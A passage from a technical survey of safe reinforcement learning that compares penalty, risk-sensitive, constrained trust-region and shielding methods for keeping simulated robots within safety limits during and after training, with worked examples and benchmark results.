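Here *D* is the longest average time any policy takes to finish from any starting state. *K* is the environment's *controllability*, which measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It approaches zero as the outcome depends more on chance. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, *D* is 100 and *K* is 1, the Minmax penalty is −200. If *K* is instead 0.01, the penalty is −20,000. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that if the reward for entering an unsafe state is below the Minmax penalty, every optimal policy minimises the probability of an unsafe ending.

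Computing *D* and *K* exactly requires knowing every policy's results, so their algorithm estimates the penalty from the range of values the learner has predicted so far. In their main experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, and a collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Ordinary TRPO learned to take risky direct routes and collided often, as did two versions with a separate limit on collisions, even with that limit set to zero. TRPO with the learned penalty collided far less but earned a lower return. Each result is an average of ten runs.

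This is good evidence that a better penalty can produce a safer final policy, but the penalty does not make learning safe, because the algorithm applies it only when the robot enters an unsafe state. Where outcomes are random, the algorithm raises the penalty slowly, with each accidental entry. Massiani and colleagues likewise state that their results concern the optimal policy, not safety while learning. Even a policy that minimises the chance of an accident may still have a high chance of one, if every policy does.

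Penalties are also a poor way to allow a small amount of risk. Suppose falls are acceptable in 1 per cent of crossings, which would let the robot take the edge route one time in ten. The best policy always takes the edge route if the penalty for a fall is below 10.1 points, and never takes it if the penalty is higher. At exactly 10.1, every mixture of the two routes has the same expected return, including one that always takes the edge route. Massiani and colleagues show that this problem arises in general when the permitted risk is above zero.

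### What a large penalty does to training

A penalty for accidents can affect an update only if the batch contains an accident or something else predicts one. Otherwise, a penalty of a million has the same effect as a penalty of one.

When an accident occurs, a huge penalty makes the estimates very noisy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the variance of the return grows roughly as *pr*², where *p* is the probability of an accident and *r* is the size of the penalty. If accidents have a probability of one in a billion and carry a penalty of ten billion points, the variance is about 100 billion. Estimating the policy's average return to within about one point would then take roughly 100 billion episodes. They argue that subtracting a baseline does not solve this, because the baseline is equally hard to estimate.

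GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which reduces noise but also discards the size of a penalty. If 15 of 16 answers earn 1 point and the last one causes damage, the bad answer's advantage is −3.87 whether its reward is −1 or −1,000,000. PPO's clip has a similar effect because it removes the incentive to lower a bad action's probability below 0.8 times its old value, however bad the action was.

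Large penalties can also discourage exploration. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties of different sizes in a small grid with a pool of lava, where a quarter of the agent's moves were replaced by random ones. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, even though larger ones do no harm in theory.

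Finally, if the penalty for an accident is large enough to reflect the harm, TRPO's theorem no longer guarantees improvement at useful step sizes. Suppose a single rare accident has an advantage of −1,000 and all other advantages lie between −1 and 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, the coefficient C in TRPO's bound rises from 39,600 to 39.6 million, while the gains from ordinary actions stay the same. The theorem can then guarantee an improvement from ordinary actions only if the KL divergence is below about 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹, and the guaranteed improvement is never more than about 0.00013 points per update.

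### Objectives that count the worst cases more

*Risk-sensitive* reinforcement learning keeps the same reward but trains the policy to maximise a different measure of return. A common choice is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. The table compares the robot's original policy with two others that usually earn 12 but sometimes cause an accident worth −1,000.

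| Policy | Expected return | CVaR, worst 10% | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always earns 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Accident once in 1,000 episodes | 10.99 | 1.88 | −89.2 |
| Accident once in a million episodes | 12.00 | 11.99 | 11.90 |

Ranking policies by CVaR rules out the policy that monotonic improvement allowed, with no change to the reward. The policy with a one-in-a-million accident still has the better CVaR, because even its worst 1 per cent of episodes are almost all successes. Ruling out that policy would require an α below about 0.05 per cent.

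Such a small α leaves very little to learn from. The standard method, as Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Return Capping*, collects a batch of episodes, keeps only the worst share α, and tries to improve on those. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise notes that only about αN of N episodes contribute to estimates of the risk of high costs. Out of 1,000 episodes, that is ten if α is 1 per cent, and on average half an episode if α is 0.05 per cent. The standard method also discards the best episodes, so the policy cannot learn from its successes. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) calls this "blindness to success" and adds a second objective that uses all the data. Mead and colleagues also change the method so that it can keep every episode.

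Better use of the data does not help when the accident is missing from it. If a policy causes an accident in one episode in 1,000, a batch of 1,000 episodes has a 37 per cent chance of containing none, and the policy then appears to earn 12 every time, even in its worst cases. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows how to evaluate a fixed policy with fewer trials when a tester can examine parts of a process separately, by concentrating on the parts that most affect the worst outcomes. But a learner that updates its policy after every batch would have to repeat the evaluation each time.

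Maximising CVaR also sets no limit on the risk a policy may take. A policy with terrible worst cases can improve steadily by this measure and still cause accidents throughout training. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that maximising any expected reward could not make their car safe without a serious variance problem, and they placed the hard safety constraints outside the learned part of the system.

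## Adding a safety constraint to the trust region

A penalty combines accidents and rewards in a single objective, so the designer has to decide how much reward would offset an accident. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets a limit on accidents, and the algorithm looks for the highest return within that limit. Several algorithms build such a limit into TRPO's update. In simulation, they often lower the average number of unsafe events considerably. However, their theorems and results both concern averages, and many of the policies they run during training still exceed the limit.

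### Constrained Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical description of a problem like the robot's. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which depend only on the current state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost for each step and a limit *d*. The task is to find the policy that

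$$\text{maximises}\quad \eta(\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \eta_C(\pi)\le d$$

where η(π) is the expected discounted return, as before, and η_C(π) is the expected discounted cost. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

In the example of the robot at the door, suppose a fall has a cost of 1 and costs are not discounted. If the expected cost is limited to 0.01, the best permitted policy takes the edge one time in ten and has an expected return of 4.41. No fixed penalty could make this mixture the only optimal policy.

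Linear programming can solve the problem exactly if the number of states is finite and the transition probabilities are known. When a robot learns by trial and error, these probabilities are unknown, and so is the expected cost of any policy it has not yet run.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

*Lagrangian methods* keep the penalty but let the algorithm set its size. The policy maximises

$$\eta(\pi)-\nu\left(\eta_C(\pi)-d\right)$$

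where ν is the *Lagrange multiplier*, the current price of one unit of cost. After each batch, the algorithm changes the price according to the cost of the policy it has just run:

$$\nu_{k+1}=\max\left(0,\ \nu_k+\alpha\left(\eta_C(\pi_k)-d\right)\right)$$

The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. This rule works with any policy-gradient method, and the versions built on PPO and TRPO are common baselines.

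The multiplier rises only after violations have happened, and it takes time to build up and to decline. For example, suppose α is 50, the multiplier starts at zero and the robot takes the edge half the time at first. The two routes are equally good when the multiplier, which acts as the penalty, is 10.1. Each update raises the probability of taking the edge by 0.1 if the multiplier is below that value and lowers it by 0.1 if the multiplier is above it.

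The probability of taking the edge first climbs to 0.8, because the multiplier needs four updates to pass 10.1. As the policy retreats, falls still exceed the limit, so the multiplier keeps growing until it reaches 21.5. By then, ten policies in a row have exceeded the limit. The multiplier now shrinks slowly, since the fall rate of a policy that never falls is only 0.01 below the limit. For 23 updates the robot never takes the edge, although it could do so one time in ten without exceeding the limit. After that, the probability moves back and forth between 0 and 0.2. The average cost is exactly at the limit, but one policy in four exceeds it.

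Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, name oscillation and overshoot as the main practical problems of a simply tuned multiplier. One remedy is PID control, a method from engineering that also accounts for how fast the cost is changing. It reduces the swings, but it still reacts only after the cost has changed.

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) ran a Lagrangian method on a simulated four-legged robot. The robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower zone. It roughly met the limit for about 350 updates. Then it learned to run, and the constraint cost rose sharply before the multiplier had increased enough to control it. Starting with a very high multiplier does not solve this in general, because the multiplier may have declined by the time the robot learns a dangerous new skill. On two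 simpler tasks, a starting value of 1,000 kept the cost within the limit but lowered the return substantially.

### Constrained policy optimisation

The same paper introduced *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), which tries to predict the cost of a new policy before running it. It computes a surrogate for cost in the same way as TRPO's surrogate for return, from cost advantages instead of reward advantages. CPO then looks for the policy that

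$$\text{maximises}\quad L_{\text{old}}(\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad L^C_{\text{old}}(\pi)\le d\quad\text{and}\quad \overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\le\delta$$

where L is the surrogate for return, L^C the surrogate for cost, and the bar marks an average over visited states.

Each update begins with a batch of episodes from the current policy. CPO uses them to estimate which direction in parameter space raises the return, which one raises the cost, and how far the current cost is from the limit. It then solves a simplified version of the problem, using the same kinds of approximation as TRPO. The solution includes a multiplier, which CPO calculates afresh for each update, so past violations do not accumulate in it. Finally, a line search shortens the step until the batch data satisfy both conditions.

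Sometimes no policy inside the trust region appears to meet the limit, usually because an earlier step overshot it. CPO then takes a *recovery step*, which ignores the reward and moves the policy as far as the trust region allows in the direction that lowers the cost fastest.

CPO's surrogate can be wrong in the same way as TRPO's. In the earlier example of running beside the stairwell, the surrogate predicted falls in 3 per cent of episodes when the true rate was 4 per cent. With a limit of 3 per cent and a trust region wide enough to allow that update, CPO would accept it.

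Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two kinds of task, one where the robot runs in a circle and one where it collects apples while avoiding bombs. They used a point-like robot, the ant and a humanoid. On the simplest tasks the cost followed the limit almost exactly. On the harder ones CPO met the limit approximately, and more consistently than the Lagrangian method, which had the same trust region. They also tried TRPO with fixed penalties on the ant's circle task. With a penalty weight of 1 the costs were enormous, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. This sensitivity to the weight is a good practical reason to set a limit instead of a penalty.

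In most of these tests, CPO constrained the real cost plus a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state. The estimate created a safety margin and gave some warning of danger. Without it, the robots still came close to meeting the limit.

### How much cost CPO's theorem allows

Achiam and colleagues prove that, after an exact CPO update,

$$\eta_C(\pi_{\text{new}})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

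Here ε_C is the largest magnitude, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the second term is about 1,400 × ε_C. If the limit is 25, an ε_C of only 0.018 allows the cost to reach 50.

If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of an endless episode can't exceed 100 under any policy. The bound passes 100 when ε_C is about 0.054, and beyond that it rules nothing out. An update could make ε_C this large by raising the probability of a collision by 5.4 percentage points in a single state, even one that the robot hardly ever visits. The comparison also makes the theorem look stronger than it is, because the benchmark limit of 25 counts unsafe events without discounting. If 25 events are spread evenly over 1,000 steps, their discounted total is only about 2.5.

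As with TRPO, the worst case is far from typical. If the divergence is at most 0.01 in every state and all cost advantages lie between −1 and 1, the theorem allows an excess of up to 198. However, the cap of 14.1 on the effect of one update applies to cost as well as return. CPO doesn't guarantee even that cap because, like TRPO, it limits only the average divergence.

The paper also gives a stricter update that subtracts the possible error from the limit in advance. A theorem shows that, with this update, every later policy would meet the limit if the values were exact and the first policy met it. CPO leaves out this correction because it would make the steps too small to be useful, so the experiments did not run the algorithm that the theorem covers.

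### Policies over the limit during training

Most comparisons of these methods use Safety Gym, a 2019 benchmark by Ray and colleagues, or its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Safety Gym has three simulated robots, which must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. Point moves on a plane, Car has two driven wheels and Doggo has four legs. *Safety-Gymnasium* adds further robots, tasks with speed limits, camera input and groups of robots, as well as code for 16 algorithms. It also replaces a software component that stopped being maintained in 2021.

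In *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021) trained each method for 20 million steps on 12 Safety Gym tasks and recorded the share of policies that exceeded the cost limit when the robot ran them. This measures safety during training more directly than a final score does. Their method, LBPO, tries to keep the cost some distance below the limit.

LBPO turns the limit for the whole episode into an allowance for each state:

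$$b=(1-\gamma)\left(d-\eta_C(\pi_{\text{old}})\right)$$

If the limit is 25, the current cost is 15 and γ is 0.99, the allowance is 0.1. In any state, the new policy's action may raise the expected future cost by at most 0.1 compared with the old policy's action. Over 100 discounted visits, these increases add up to at most 10, which is the gap between the current cost and the limit. Unlike CPO's surrogate, this bound holds however the new policy changes the states the robot visits, provided the cost estimates are exact.

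To keep the policy within the allowance, LBPO adds a *barrier*, a penalty that grows without limit as the increase *x* approaches *b*:

$$-\beta\ln(b-x)$$

In practice, LBPO uses only the slope of this curve at the old policy, β/b, so it acts like a penalty whose weight is 10β when the allowance b is 0.1 and 100β when it is 0.01. This weight becomes large before the cost exceeds the limit, unlike a Lagrange multiplier, which becomes large afterwards.

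The table shows the share of policies over the limit, followed by the final return as a share of what unconstrained PPO earned.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | LBPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal, level 1 | 48%, 83% | 79%, 45% | 4%, 48% |
| Point, goal, level 2 | 60%, 20% | 75%, 0% | 34%, 3% |
| Point, push, level 2 | 51%, 48% | 66%, 21% | 0%, 36% |
| Car, goal, level 1 | 56%, 45% | 89%, 8% | 3%, 38% |
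| Car, push, level 2 | 58%, 35% | 49%, 40% | 3%, 43% |
| Doggo, goal, level 1 | 90%, 0% | 0%, 0.3% | 0%, 0.7% |

Across the eight tasks with the Point and Car robots, an average of 55 per cent of CPO's policies exceeded the limit, compared with 53 per cent for the Lagrangian method and 6 per cent for LBPO. This may be partly because CPO aims for the limit whenever that would increase reward, and a policy aimed at the limit will often exceed it when estimates are noisy. Sikchi and colleagues argue that most of CPO's safety comes from correcting violations after they occur rather than preventing them.

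LBPO's advantage has two qualifications. First, it started from a policy that Sikchi and colleagues had already trained to keep the cost low, and a robot may hit hazards during that initial training. On the second goal task with the Point robot, even training for safety alone did not produce a policy within the limit, which may explain why a third of LBPO's policies there were unsafe. Second, CPO and LBPO stayed within the limit throughout on all four Doggo tasks largely because the robots had not learned to do them. Both methods earned less than 2 per cent of PPO's return.

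The share of unsafe policies also does not measure how unsafe they were, so a policy with a cost of 26 counts the same as one with a cost of 260.

### Trust regions made only of safe policies

Milosevic and colleagues build the limit into the measure of distance itself. Their method, C-TRPO, is based on the safety margin *m*, the difference between the limit and a policy's expected cost. With the version of the formula that they used in their experiments, the distance from the old policy to a new one is

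$$\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}})+\beta\left(m_{\text{old}}\ln\frac{m_{\text{old}}}{m_{\text{new}}}-m_{\text{old}}+m_{\text{new}}\right)$$

The second term is zero if the margin stays the same and grows to infinity as the new margin approaches zero, so no trust region of finite size can contain a policy at the limit. With β at 1 and a maximum distance of 0.01, an update can raise the expected cost by at most 0.44 if the margin is 10, by 0.13 if it is 1, and by 0.038 if it is 0.1. The policy can approach the limit in ever smaller steps but can't cross it. CPO's constraint, by comparison, has no effect on the step until a single update could reach the limit.

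If every calculation were exact and the first policy safe, every later policy would be safe too. Milosevic and colleagues also prove that, with infinitely small steps and a sufficiently flexible policy, the method stays within the limit and reaches the best safe policy. But the distance depends on the new policy's expected cost, which nobody knows until the robot has run it. The practical algorithm estimates this cost with the same surrogate as CPO, so it can exceed the limit. When it does, it takes recovery steps until the cost is below 80 per cent of the limit, so that it doesn't immediately exceed the limit again.

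To compare safety during training, Milosevic and colleagues use *cost regret*, the sum of all excess costs:

$$\sum_{k}\max\left(0,\ \eta_C(\pi_k)-d\right)$$

A policy below the limit adds nothing to the regret, so safe policies cannot compensate for unsafe ones. The table gives the regret on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks after 10 million steps, averaged over five runs with less weight on extreme ones. "Penalised PPO" is the method its inventors call P3O, which is unrelated to the soft-clipping algorithm of the same name.

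| Task | C-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | Penalised PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 244 | 1,324 | 2,774 | 11 |
| Half cheetah, speed limit | 105 | 1,142 | 2,547 | 228 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,056 | 3,568 | 6,076 | 14 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 186 | 117 | 1,110 | 0 |
| Racecar, circle | 1,466 | 2,247 | 4,890 | 1,368 |
| Point, goal | 2,460 | 2,532 | 4,095 | 1,215 |
| Point, push | 2,626 | 2,701 | 2,828 | 832 |
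| Car, buttons | 6,300 | 6,067 | 10,343 | 12,134 |

C-TRPO's regret was clearly lower than CPO's on three tasks, all with a speed limit. On the other five tasks, the margins of uncertainty overlapped. The distance measure itself seems to matter, because C-TRPO without the 80 per cent rule still had lower regret overall than CPO with it.

The results probably differ between tasks because some costs are easier to predict than others. A robot that runs too fast usually does so on many steps, which gives the estimator many examples, while a robot that brushes against a vase may do so only once in an episode. When Milosevic and colleagues added noise to the cost estimates on the ant task, regret rose. C-TRPO's final cost was also above the benchmark's usual limit of 25 on three of the four tasks without a speed limit.

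Penalised PPO had the lowest regret on six of the eight tasks. Its return was close to C-TRPO's on three of the four speed-limit tasks and higher on the fourth, the half cheetah. But it earned only 0.9 on the racecar task, compared with C-TRPO's 30.3, and 5.7 on the Point robot's goal task, compared with 20.9. A method that stays well below the limit can be safer without a theoretical guarantee, but on some tasks it gives up most of the reward.

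### When the limit is zero

The natural limit for collisions with a person is zero. Since costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that violations have zero probability, so a CMDP with this limit matches the strictest safety requirement. It also reveals weaknesses that can go unnoticed with a limit of 25.

With a cost limit of zero, a Lagrange multiplier can only rise, because each update adds α times the difference between the cost and the limit, which is never negative. Wagner and colleagues point out that the results therefore depend heavily on the multiplier's starting value. If it starts too small, the policy is unsafe for a long time, and if it starts too large, it stays too large.

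CPO can fail in the opposite way, by avoiding the part of the task it needs to learn. In the earlier example of the room with one safe and one unsafe action, the KL limit prevents the unsafe action's probability from reaching zero, so the expected cost stays above zero and every update is a recovery step. If two possible updates give the actions inside the room the same probabilities but one makes entering more likely, that one has a higher expected cost and uses more of the trust region, so CPO never chooses it.

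Suppose the robot enters 10 per cent of the time and takes the unsafe action half the time it is inside. If the steps are small and the estimates exact, each recovery step lowers both probabilities. By the time the unsafe action has almost disappeared, the robot enters only about 5 per cent of the time and earns about 5 per cent of the best possible return. It could now enter safely, but CPO does nothing to encourage this while any cost remains. Here the safety constraint itself stops the policy from exploring, an effect that clipping or a narrow bell curve can have by accident.

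Wagner and colleagues' method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only part of the greatest cost reduction possible within the trust region, normally 75 per cent. It can use the rest of the step to raise the return. In the room, making the unsafe action rarer both lowers the cost and raises the return, so more of each update goes to changing the policy there. Once the action is rare enough, entering the room adds little to the cost. Wagner and colleagues prove that, for problems with a finite number of states, exact updates reduce the cost to its minimum and raise the return to the highest value possible at that minimum.

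The practical version of SB-TRPO calculates one TRPO step for return and one for cost, then mixes them. If the return step would raise the cost by 2 and the cost step would lower it by 4, the mixture must lower it by at least 3. SB-TRPO therefore gives the cost step a weight of 5/6, the smallest that meets this requirement.

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, setting the limits for all the other methods to zero. Each method had five runs of 20 million steps. The table gives the share of episodes without any violation and then the average return, both at the end of training.

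| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | C-TRPO | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 86%, 8.7 | 99%, 0.96 | 97%, 0.56 | 99%, 7.5 |
| Car, goal | 45%, 2.6 | 82%, −0.89 | 89%, −2.1 | 66%, 2.1 |
| Point, goal | 47%, 2.8 | 86%, −1.5 | 88%, −2.5 | 68%, 2.4 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 57%, 40 | 99%, −3.8 | 97%, −18 | 98%, 49 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 58%, 890 | 100%, 880 | 100%, 4.2 | 100%, 860 |

CPO and C-TRPO were safer than SB-TRPO on the two goal tasks, but their negative returns mean that the robots tended to move away from the goals. On the car's circle task, their updates mostly pointed at right angles to, or away from, the direction that would raise the return, which suggests that they spent much of training recovering from constraint violations. On the hopper, however, CPO did as well as SB-TRPO.

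Raising the limit helps CPO learn but makes it less safe. On the car's circle task, a limit of 15 reduced the share of episodes without violations from 99 to 54 per cent. Average return, with unsafe episodes counted as zero, rose from 0.96 to 8.3. The best limit varies so much between tasks that Wagner and colleagues object to tuning it. In their view, the number of acceptable catastrophes is part of the problem's definition and shouldn't depend on what helps an algorithm learn.

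SB-TRPO offers a better compromise than the other methods on most of these tasks, but it does not make the robot safe. After 20 million steps, about a third of its episodes on the goal tasks still contained a violation. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to noisy gradients and to costs that appear only when the robot touches something, so it learns little from near misses. On the car's circle task, some policies that had almost stopped violating the limit began violating it again, because the update does not measure how close a safe policy is to an unsafe one.

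### From average cost to every episode

Among these methods, LBPO and C-TRPO provide the best evidence that an algorithm can lower the average cost during training, not only at the end. A lower average may be enough for a cost such as motor wear, but neither method guarantees a limit on the cost of an individual episode. Even CPO's ideal update, with all its corrections, would only keep each policy's *expected* cost within the limit.

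When the safety constraint has a limit of zero, the trust region becomes an obstacle to meeting it. As in the room, an algorithm that limits KL(old ‖ new) can make a dangerous action rarer with every update but never rule it out. SB-TRPO's convergence theorem is compatible with this because it describes what the policy approaches after infinitely many updates. A robot may have many accidents during those updates.

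Wagner and colleagues do not try to make exploration safe with their method. They recommend separate safeguards even for the trained policy, because none of the methods they tested came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks.

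## Checking actions before they are taken

A penalty, a cost limit or a trust region changes how likely the policy is to choose a dangerous action. A *shield* is a separate component that checks each action the policy proposes before the robot carries it out, and replaces any that fail the check. It can rule out an action completely, which a PPO policy usually can't do on its own.

Since the robot relies on the check at every step, even rare errors add up. Suppose a fatal action gets through at one step in 10,000. The chance of completing an episode of 1,000 steps is then 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 90.5 per cent, so about 9.5 per cent of episodes end in disaster. To keep the chance of any disaster below 1 per cent over 10,000 such episodes, the rate would have to be about one in a billion steps. This rate depends on the policy as well as the check. If the policy proposes a fatal action at one step in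 100 and the check misses one fatal action in 100, a fatal action gets through at one step in 10,000.

### Shields computed from a model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the shield before learning starts, using a formal rule and a simplified model of the environment. They write the rule in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a rule against choosing a certain action in three consecutive states.

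The computation has to look further ahead than the next step. Suppose the robot approaches the stairwell at a speed of 0 to 3 squares per step. At each step it can change its speed by one or keep it, and it then moves at the resulting speed. If it brakes from speed 3, it moves two more squares, then one, then none, so it needs three free squares to stop. At speed 3 with only two free squares left, it will fall whichever actions it takes.

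To find such states, the algorithm first marks every state in which the robot has fallen. It then marks any state where every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield forbids any action that could lead to a marked state. For example, if the robot is at speed 2 with five free squares, accelerating would leave it at speed 3 with two free squares, so the shield forbids it. Keeping its speed leaves three free squares, which is enough. Checking only one step ahead would have allowed the acceleration.

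The guarantee covers every policy, trained or untrained, because the shield does not depend on how the learner works. But it applies to the real robot only if the model's assumptions hold. If the floor is wet and braking takes longer than in the model, the robot falls even though the proof is still valid for the model. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that some model is unavoidable when the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment, because without one the shield cannot determine which actions to permit. In their experiments, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases learned better.

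### Moving an action to the nearest safe one

When actions are continuous, the check can alter a proposal slightly instead of replacing it. *Projection* picks the permitted action closest to the proposed action *a*:

$$a_{\text{exec}}=\arg\min_{a'\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\|a'-a\|^2$$

Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.3 metres from the stairwell and is now 0.5 metres away. For the next half second, the policy proposes moving at 1 metre per second along the edge and 0.6 metres per second towards it. This would leave the robot 0.2 metres from the stairwell. The projection reduces the speed towards the edge to 0.4 metres per second and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

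Gal Dalal and colleagues proposed a *safety layer* of this kind in 2018. It models the change in a safety measurement, such as the distance to the stairwell, as a linear function of the action, so a short formula gives the nearest safe action. The linear model must be learned from data, and collecting that data may involve safety violations. Bharadhwaj and colleagues class the method as unsafe during training.

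*Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes instead that the designer supplies a rule stating which actions are safe in each state. The learner proposes actions without constraint, and a "guardian" projects them onto the safe set. The learner stores the action actually taken, and its value estimates count only safe future actions. On 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps of play in each, the method achieved a mean normalised score of 3.02, 45 per cent above earlier methods that also combined stored and new data. This shows that a guarded learner can perform well, but its safety depends on the rule being correct.

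ATACOM, short for "Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold", uses the physics of the robot. The designer supplies equations for how the robot moves and for each constraint, written so that k(s) must stay at or below zero. The *slack* μ is the remaining margin, −k(s). ATACOM converts each proposal into a movement under which the slack changes at the rate

$$\dot\mu=(e^{\beta\mu}-1)\,u_\mu$$

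where u_μ is the part of the control signal that acts on the slack. With β at 1, the factor in brackets is 1.72 when the slack is 1, 0.105 when it is 0.1, and 0.010 when it is 0.01. The robot can therefore approach the limit only ever more slowly, but it can still move freely alongside it. A smaller β keeps it further away.

The factor also slows movement away from the limit, so a robot near the stairwell has trouble getting away from it. To fix this, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate whether the proposed action would reduce each constraint's slack, and ignore any constraint whose slack it would not reduce. With a perfect model the original guarantee still holds, because the change frees only safe movements.

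They tested the change on a simulated drone and on simulated robot arms playing air hockey, with 15 runs per experiment. The new version learned faster than the original on every task and usually reached better final performance. Violations were close to zero for both, though the new version had slightly more early in training. On the most realistic air hockey task, faster movements could cause small violations because ATACOM's model left out the motors' torques and the low-level controller. The safety layer made learning possible on this task, which an unconstrained learner could not learn at all. An earlier version of ATACOM has refined a policy on a real air hockey robot, but all the experiments with the new version were in simulation.

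### Learned estimates of danger

If nobody can write down a model or a rule, the robot can learn a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the probability of a later failure after each action. Bharadhwaj and colleagues train theirs to overestimate this probability. Training fits the observed failures, but it also raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the stored data. Untried actions therefore tend to look more dangerous than tried ones.

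Before each step, the policy draws an action, and the robot takes it only if its estimated probability of failure is no higher than a threshold. The threshold has the same form as LBPO's allowance. It is (1 − γ) times the gap between χ, the permitted probability of failure per episode, and the average failure rate in the previous round of training. If χ is 0.03, the previous round's failure rate is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the threshold is 0.0002. If the failure rate reaches 0.03, the threshold falls to zero. When an action fails the check, the policy draws again, up to 100 times. If none passes, the robot takes the action with the lowest estimated probability of failure.

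This procedure works only if the policy still gives some probability to safe actions. If 99 per cent of its draws are unsafe, 100 draws have a 37 per cent chance of including no safe action. PPO can narrow its policy too early, which also weakens the check.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues combined the critic with a TRPO-style update and a Lagrange multiplier. Their theorem bounds the failure probability of each new policy. The bound contains the same error term as CPO's, about 1,400 × ε_C at the same settings. The critic's overestimate helps offset this term, but would have to average 14 times ε_C to cancel it. Without the overestimate, the bound exceeds 1 once ε_C is above about 0.0007, so it places no limit on the failure probability.

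The experimental results are more encouraging than the bound. The experiments covered five simulated tasks, including an arm that had to push a block without toppling it and a four-legged robot that had to walk without falling. With χ at 0.03 and four runs per task, the method had up to 50 per cent fewer failures than earlier methods and earned similar or higher rewards. CPO also reached a failure rate near zero, but later. Even with χ at zero, there were quite a few failures, mostly early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate. Stricter limits also slowed learning.

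A robot can also switch to a different policy when it is in danger. *Leave No Trace*, a method from 2017, trains one policy for the task and another that returns the robot to its starting position when a critic detects danger. Brijen Thananjeyan and colleagues introduced *Recovery RL* in 2020. In this method, a critic checks each action the task policy proposes, and a recovery policy acts instead if the estimated risk is too high. The recovery policy is trained only to reduce risk, so it may have learned to brake even if the task policy never brakes. But the critic must detect the danger while braking can still help, and both the critic and the recovery policy need examples of danger to learn from. Recovery RL takes these from data collected before the main training begins.

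### A budget for risk

A conventional shield is poorly suited to requirements that permit some risk. Under a limit of 0.01 falls per crossing, the robot at the door could take the edge route one time in ten, but a shield that forbids every action that could cause a fall would never allow it. *ProSh* therefore checks the probabilities the policy assigns to actions instead of a single proposed action.

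Each episode starts with a risk budget equal to the cost limit, or slightly below it. A *backup critic* estimates the lowest expected cost that the robot can still achieve after each action. If the average cost of the proposed mixture of actions exceeds the budget, ProSh blends the mixture with the safest action. Without discounting, the share of the safest action that it adds is

$$\lambda=\frac{t-x}{t-q}$$

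where *t* is the expected cost of the proposed mixture, *x* the budget and *q* the expected cost of the safest action.

Suppose the policy proposes each route with a probability of 0.5. The edge leads to 0.1 falls on average and the wall to none, so *t* is 0.05. With a budget of 0.01, λ is 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. ProSh takes the wall in 80 per cent of cases and follows the original mixture in the other 20 per cent. The edge's probability therefore drops to 0.1, which gives the best permitted policy.

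ProSh's guarantee applies throughout training and does not require a model, but it depends on the backup critic. If the critic's largest error anywhere is Δ, the expected cost exceeds the starting budget by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.05 allows an excess of 9.9, almost as much as the limit of 10 that most of the experiments used. An untrained critic can have a much larger error. Like CPO's theorem, this one limits only the average cost.

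The experiments used six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three runs of each. ProSh's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training on the half cheetah and hopper speed-limit tasks, and after the first few steps on the two tasks where the robot had to circle inside a boundary. On the two goal tasks, the average stayed within the limit, but the variation between runs crossed it on the car's task. CPO exceeded the limit on all six tasks, at least when the variation between runs is included, and earned somewhat more reward than ProSh on the goal tasks. PPO-Saute, a version of PPO that includes the remaining safety budget in the policy's input, was at least as safe as ProSh on the goal tasks but earned almost no reward. On the hopper task, it was safe and earned the most reward.

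### A shield that adapts to the floor

A robot may have to act on a floor that is more slippery than the ones it trained on. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) use a shield that infers such changes from the robot's recent movements. They vary gravity, friction, mass, damping and inertia between episodes without giving the robot the new values.

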